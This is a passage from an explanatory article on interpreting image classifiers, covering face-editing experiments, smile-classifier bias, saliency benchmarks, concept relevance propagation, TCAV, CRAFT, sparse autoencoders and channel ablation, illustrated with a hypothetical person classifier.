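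They then used each control to try to raise the scores of classifiers trained on celebrity photographs:

- For smiling, changing the shape of the mouth worked, but changing skin colour did not.
- For pale skin, changing the colour of the face worked, and the other controls had little influence.
- For heavy make-up, changing lip colour worked. Changing skin colour gave results that the researchers found puzzling.
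- For attractiveness, the edits that raised the score included redder lips, a smaller mouth and lighter skin.

The results for smiling and pale skin are reassuring because the labels suggest which features should matter. These results also show that separate controls can produce different outcomes for features of the same face. However, Li and colleagues show only example images and do not count how often each edit worked.

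The controls also change parts of the picture outside the mouth. In a test on 2,000 generated faces, the four strongest directions of a broader control for the mouth's appearance changed the mouth area by 0.081 on average and the rest of the picture by 0.017. If these are averages per pixel and the mouth fills 2 per cent of the picture, about ten times as much total change falls outside the mouth as inside it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such unintended changes may affect the explanation. The risk is greater because the method follows the classifier's gradient, so it can raise the score through these changes. For a person classifier, it would be better to choose the edits in advance and measure the changes outside the lips. This check is still needed with newer generators, since Ramesh and colleagues had to discard many edited faces in 2026 because other features had changed.

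### A smile score that changes while the mouth stays the same

A highlighted mouth is easy to interpret when a classifier is meant to detect smiles, but even then the score can depend on other features. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a smile classifier on generated faces. For each of several attributes, such as youth or heavy make-up, they took the generator's codes for 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it. They found the direction that best separated the two groups and moved the codes of new faces along it.

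The researchers made smiling equally common in both groups so that the direction would not simply add or remove a smile. The classifier's answer still flipped on some faces whose mouths looked nearly identical before and after the edit, so something other than the visible expression affected it. The experiment doesn't show that lip colour was responsible, because the heavy make-up edit also changed some people's hair and the researchers judged only by eye that the expressions had stayed the same.

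The classifier's errors on real photographs also differed with lipstick:

| Photographs | Non-smiling faces classified as smiling | Smiling faces missed |
|---|---|---|
| With lipstick | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| Without lipstick | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Labelled not male | 16.5% | 5.0% |
| Labelled male | 11.9% | 11.2% |

The classifier was more likely to label a face "smiling" when it had lipstick. But the difference between the dataset's two gender labels was almost as large, and lipstick is much more common among women. As with the gaps between skin-tone groups, we can't identify the feature responsible from the error rates alone. Recolouring the lips in the same photographs would show whether lip colour matters.

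### Make-up on real faces

Make-up can change the colour of a face without editing software. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) used make-up to check what its edited images suggested about another smile classifier.

Their method alters a photograph until the classifier changes its answer. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, filters out changes that would look like speckle. A final step restores the parts of the photograph that didn't need to change. Looking through the results, the researchers noticed that high cheekbones and red cheeks seemed to count as signs of smiling.

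They then photographed real people. The classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. This supports the idea that the classifier used cheek colour. A map highlighting the cheeks could not have shown whether it used their colour or their shape. However, the demonstration was small, and a slight change in expression or lighting between two photographs could also change the score.

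A similar test would suit a person classifier. The researcher could photograph the same people with bare lips, red lipstick, clear balm, and make-up that matches their skin. Clear balm would be the sham treatment, because it involves the same handling and adds some shine but little colour. Taking several photographs in each condition, in random order, would reduce the effect of chance changes in expression. The researcher would still need software to make the filled-in version, which has no mouth.

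### A benchmark that alters one region

Williford and colleagues built a benchmark for saliency maps in face recognition by altering one region of a face at a time. The eight regions include the mouth, the nose, each eye, the eyebrows, and the cheeks and jaw. They started with 561 photographs of 95 people and used software to replace the pixels in each region with newly generated ones, which gave 4,488 altered photographs.

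A mapping method receives two photographs of the same person and a copy of the second with one region altered. It must highlight what makes the first photograph match the real person better than the altered one. To score the map, researchers replace the highlighted pixels with those from an altered version of the first photograph and check whether the network now matches the resulting image to the altered identity. They also count the unaltered pixels the map wrongly highlighted.

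For one network, ResNet-101, the best method at a 1 per cent rate of wrongly highlighted pixels changed the identity in 43.8 per cent of cases overall. It did so in 69.1 per cent of cases for the nose, 62.7 per cent for the eyes and 72.3 per cent for the eyebrows. Because the overall figure is an average weighted by the number of cases, the remaining regions, which include the mouth, must have averaged below 43.8 per cent. The mouth's own figure may have been higher or lower. At a 5 per cent rate of wrongly highlighted pixels, the overall figure rose to 81.6 per cent.

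This kind of regional ground truth can test whether a map highlights the region that changed the network's decision, but not which property of that region mattered, because a newly generated mouth may differ from the original in both shape and colour. It also doesn't test whether a mouth needs to be present, since the edited face still has one. A good person classifier should give both the original and the edited face high scores, so a version of the benchmark for person classifiers would also need edits that fill the mouth in with skin.

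The benchmark also excludes cases in which the network can't distinguish the original identity from the altered one. Only 543 of the 3,648 comparisons remained for ResNet-101. This makes sense for testing maps, because a map can't correctly explain a difference that the network doesn't detect. But a researcher who wants to know whether a classifier uses the mouth should keep those cases, since they show how often changing the mouth made no difference.

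## Can looking inside the network answer the question instead?

Looking inside a person classifier can show which channels raised the score on a face, but someone still has to find out what each channel responds to. If a channel's example images all show mouths, it could respond to mouths, to red or to a dark horizontal line, and telling these apart takes the same kind of edit as before. Internal methods are still worth using, mainly because they can suggest features that nobody had thought to test.

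### A separate map for each channel

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) keeps separate the channels that Grad-CAM adds together. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it on a bird classifier and a photograph of a northern flicker. An ordinary saliency map highlighted the bird's head, especially its black eye and a red stripe. Achtibat and colleagues point out that this map doesn't show whether the network used the colour of these parts, their shape or both.

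CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the cat and horse maps in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues. It has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and take the raw score as the amount of "relevance" to share out.
2. Work backwards through the layers. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed to it.
3. At a chosen layer, keep the relevance of one channel and set the relevance of the others to zero.
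4. Continue back to the pixels, which gives a map for that channel alone.
5. Search a collection of images for those in which the channel had the most relevance, and display the parts of them that mattered.

For step 2, suppose unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and input $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to its total $z_j$. The input then receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

If a unit with a relevance of 2 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 1.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second. This basic rule preserves the total relevance, so a channel's map sums to that channel's share of the score.

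The photograph in the running example has a raw score of about 2.94. If only three channels mattered, CRP might give this result:

| Channel | Relevance | Where its map is warm | What its example images show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60 | Edge of the face | Heads against plain backgrounds |
| B | 0.90 | Cheeks and forehead | Faces, hands and bare arms |
| C | 0.44 | Lower face | Mouths |

If the labels "shape", "skin colour" and "mouth" were right for these channels, CRP would separate classifiers that have identical Grad-CAM maps. It would assign the whole 2.94 to channel B for a classifier that used only skin colour, and 0.98 to each channel for one that used all three features equally.

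For the northern flicker, CRP found channels that Achtibat and colleagues named "red spot" and "black eyes", and others they named "dots". The dotted texture contributed most. The example images for the "red spot" channel were all red, which suggests that colour mattered, but the researchers say they based the names on their subjective reading of the images.

They also trained a network to estimate age from faces. On three photographs, the ordinary maps all highlighted the eyes, although the network put the people in different age groups (3–7, 25–32 and over 60). The channels' example images suggested a difference that the maps could not show: large irises in the first case, visible whites and eyebrows in the second, and wrinkles in the third.

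Example images can also help people who aren't specialists. Achtibat and colleagues trained one object classifier to use a black border around the picture and another to ignore it, then asked people whether the border had affected particular predictions. With 25 participants per method, people were right 80.9 per cent of the time with CRP and 63.7 per cent with Grad-CAM, though they rated CRP the least clear of the five methods tested. This question was easier than the one about the face because the participants knew which feature to look for and a border lies apart from the main object.

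### Patterns spread over several channels

A network doesn't have to store each feature in its own channel. Skin colour might be spread over twenty channels, each of which also responds to something else. Several methods therefore look for combinations of channels (directions in the network's internal values).

Concept activation vectors, or TCAV, start from a feature that the researcher has chosen. Been Kim and colleagues published the method in 2018. To test for lips, the researcher collects images of lips and random images without them, runs both sets through the network, and trains a simple linear classifier to separate the internal values at one layer. The direction that separates them is the concept activation vector $v$. The network's sensitivity on a photograph is the derivative of its score along that direction:

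$$S=\nabla_a s\cdot v$$

$a$ stands for the internal values at that layer. The TCAV score is the share of person photographs for which $S$ is positive. If $S$ is positive for 430 out of 500 photographs, the score is 0.86. The researcher compares this score with those for directions learned from random sets of images, since some directions will score highly by chance.

The score does not reflect the size of $S$, so a very slight sensitivity on 430 photographs counts as much as a strong one. It also depends on the example images. If all the lips in them are red, $v$ may be a direction for red rather than for lips. To prevent this, the researcher could add red objects to the images without lips and recolour the lips in the others, but this would mean making many of the images that an edit experiment needs. Achtibat and colleagues also object that methods of this type require labelled examples,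 which limits them to features somebody already had in mind.

CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, finds recurring parts without such labels. It cuts photographs of one class into crops and puts their internal values into a matrix $A$, with a row for each crop and a column for each channel. It then approximates this matrix as a product of two smaller ones without negative entries:

$$A\approx UW$$

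With 1,000 crops, 512 channels and 10 parts, $U$ has 1,000 rows and 10 columns, and $W$ has 10 rows and 512 columns. Each row of $W$ describes one part as a combination of channels that tends to recur, and $U$ records how much of each part each crop contains. CRAFT then varies these amounts to estimate how strongly each part affects the score. On photographs of people, one part might be strongest in crops of cheeks, and the researcher would still have to find out whether it stood for their colour or their shading.

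### Sparse autoencoders

Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained on the internal values of a larger one. The encoder turns the values $h$ at one place in the image into a longer list of numbers $z_k$, most of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the original values from that list:

$$h\approx b+\sum_k z_k d_k$$

Each unit $k$ has a fixed direction $d_k$, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt values and using too many units at once. Researchers hope that each unit will then respond to one recognisable pattern, even where the original channels each respond to several.

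The evidence on whether this works for images is mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports valid and interpretable units in several kinds of vision model. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion from 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection. The autoencoders accounted for 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in the networks' internal values, but this didn't make their units easy to interpret.

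To measure a unit's interpretability, Chiaburu and colleagues gave a language model captions of small parts of five images, along with the unit's activity on each part. The language model described what the unit responded to, then used this description to predict the unit's activity on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. The captions may account for some of the error, since turning an image into words discards detail. But this measure did not correlate with another one designed to show whether each unit responds to a single pattern, so it isn't clear which units a researcher should trust.

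### Naming a channel

The original ambiguity returns when we try to name a channel or unit. Suppose channel C's example images all show mouths. The table gives the expected response under three explanations.

| Image | Responds to red | Responds to a dark horizontal line | Responds to mouths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original face | High | High | High |
| Lips given the skin's hue but left darker | Low | High | High |
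| Red patch on a wall | High | Low | Low |
| Dark horizontal line on a wall | Low | High | Low |

The example images match only the first row, where all three explanations agree. The other rows are edit experiments that measure the channel's activity instead of the classifier's score. The channel may also respond only to a combination, such as a dark line within a red area, so more edits may be needed.

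Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, raised or lowered the value of one unit of a sparse autoencoder and used a decoder to turn the altered internal values back into a picture. One unit's example images showed birds with pale tail feathers, but many of the birds were also in flight or had prominent tails. Raising the unit's value made the tail whiter, which suggested that the unit represented colour rather than pose.

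Gu and colleagues tested this by giving a language model the evidence about a unit and asking which of two similar photographs would activate it more. They used 1,000 units and five pairs of photographs for each. With bird photographs and a vision network called DINOv3, the language model was right 66.3 per cent of the time when given only the images that activated the unit most, and 73.0 per cent when also given images that hardly activated it. Adding the altered pictures raised accuracy to 74.8 per cent.

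Adding the altered pictures to the examples of high and low activity helped in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, but the gains were small. The intervention moved the unit's activity in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time, so the altered pictures may show changes that have little to do with that unit. Contrasting images with high and low activity produced the larger gain. This is a good reason, when studying a person classifier, to look at faces that fail to activate a "mouth" channel as well as those that activate it.

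The problem remains when the naming is automatic. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) gave CRP's example images and maps to a language model, which named each channel and explained its part in the prediction. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, one channel highlighted the French fries, but its example images showed wooden sticks and matchsticks. The language model named the channel "parallel wooden cylindrical objects" and attributed the match to their elongated shape. That may be right, but fries and bare wood also have similar colours, and the researchers didn't test whether recolouring either one changed the channel's response.

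Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to judge these explanations for eight photographs, with five channels for each. The volunteers agreed in 61 per cent of responses that the description identified the highlighted areas of the photograph, disagreed in 26 per cent and were unsure in the rest. Agreement was 85 per cent for the most relevant channel and between 52 and 58 per cent for the other four. Even complete agreement would only show that the descriptions seemed reasonable to people, because the study had no independent record of what each channel responded to.

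A single channel can also respond to several patterns. In an object-recognition network, Achtibat and colleagues found one that responded to white lettering in watermarks, a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs. These may have thin white lines in common. But the images that activated such channels most strongly showed no sign of watermarks, which appeared only when the researchers chose images by relevance. Someone who looked at a few strongly activating images could easily have missed that use of the channel.

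The location of a unit's activity can also be misleading. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced units in a vision transformer back to the parts of the image that caused their activity. A unit that seemed to respond to open mouths also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name. Judging by eye, they estimated that about 14 of the first 100 units in one of the later layers were most active somewhere other than the parts that caused the activity. A unit could therefore be active over the background and still depend on a face.

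### Switching channels off

An active channel doesn't necessarily affect the decision. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a unit's most activating images can look coherent without showing that the unit influences what the model does. A researcher can test for influence by setting the channel's values to zero, running the rest of the network, and measuring the new score.

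Achtibat and colleagues studied four channels that responded to buttons and keys in photographs of both laptops and remote controls. In the CRP analysis, two that responded to round buttons supported "remote control" and counted against "laptop", while one that responded to keyboard keys did the reverse. The fourth was active on both kinds of photograph but had little or no relevance to either answer. Similarly, a "mouth" channel might be active on every face and contribute nothing to "person".

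Relevance scores are calculated, so they need to be checked by changing the network and measuring the effect. Achtibat and colleagues did this with 250 photographs that an object-recognition network had classified confidently. In a late layer with 512 channels, they switched off the most relevant channels first. Switching off 14 reduced the network's confidence by 85 per cent on average, 16 reduced it by 90 per cent and 20 by 95 per cent. When they started with the least relevant, confidence stayed high until only a few channels remained. This is good evidence that the network depended on the channels ranked most relevant, but it doesn't test whether the names given to those channels are accurate.

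In one example, several channels relevant to the label "swimming trunks" had bare skin in their example images, and the network's confidence in that label fell quickly as the researchers switched those channels off. So the network's answer depended on channels that respond to something about bare skin. The test doesn't show whether they respond to the skin's hue, its lightness, its smoothness or the shape of a torso.

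Suppose the person classifier's later layers just add up the contributions of channels A, B and C. Switching off C would lower the raw score from 2.94 to 2.50 and the final score from 0.95 to 0.92. Switching off B instead would lower the final score to 0.88, and switching off A would lower it to 0.79. In a real network, the drops may not match the relevances, because one channel can compensate for the loss of another. The researcher should therefore also switch off channels in combination, as the eight-version experiment does with features.

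A small drop has other possible causes. The researcher may have picked the wrong layer, since some networks have shortcut connections that carry information around a layer. In a ResNet-34, Achtibat and colleagues switched off every channel in a layer that had received only about 0.6 per cent of the relevance, and average confidence remained above 80 per cent. The mouth might also have affected the score through channels the researcher left on.

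A large drop can mislead as well. The channel may rarely be zero when the other channels have the values they do, so the score may drop because the rest of the network is reacting to an unusual input. Replacing the channel's values with their average over many photographs is gentler, and using values from a photograph that differs in a known way is better still. Achtibat and colleagues did something similar with a classifier of skin lesions that had learned to use the colourful sticking plasters in some photographs. They copied the internal values for a plaster into the network as it processed 160 photographs without one, and the score for a harmless kind of mole rose. In 25 other photographs, replacing the plaster's values with those for plain skin lowered the score.

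A researcher can combine an internal test with an edit by painting over the lips, recording channel C's values on the edited photograph, and copying only those values into a run on the original. Suppose the edit lowers the raw score by 0.40. If copying channel C's values lowers it by 0.38, most of the effect probably passes through that channel. If it drops by only 0.05, the network mainly uses other channels to detect the change, whatever channel C's example images show.

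### Finding features to test

An edit experiment can only test features that a researcher thinks of, but methods that look inside the network can suggest others. Achtibat and colleagues found an unexpected feature in a classifier trained to label faces as male or female. On a correctly labelled photograph of a woman, the saliency map showed that her yellow collar counted against "female". The example images for two of the most influential channels in that region showed shirt collars of the kind people wear with a tie, so the researchers concluded that the network associated such collars with men. Someone who saw only the map might have blamed the colour instead.

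Nobody recoloured or removed the collar to confirm this, but a researcher could run that kind of test on a person classifier that had a similar channel. They would add collars to the list of features and make versions of each photograph with and without them. That doubles the number of versions, so it makes sense to switch the channel off first and add collars only if the score falls.

The search takes work because each channel has its own example images to examine, and in the late layer described above, it took an average of 58 channels to account for 85 per cent of the relevance on a single photograph. The search also requires access to the network's internal values and usually a large set of suitable photographs. Companies that sell a person classifier as an online service rarely give customers access to those values. Customers can still look for unexpected features in an open network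 trained for the same task, but they would then have to test each one on the company's classifier by editing photographs.
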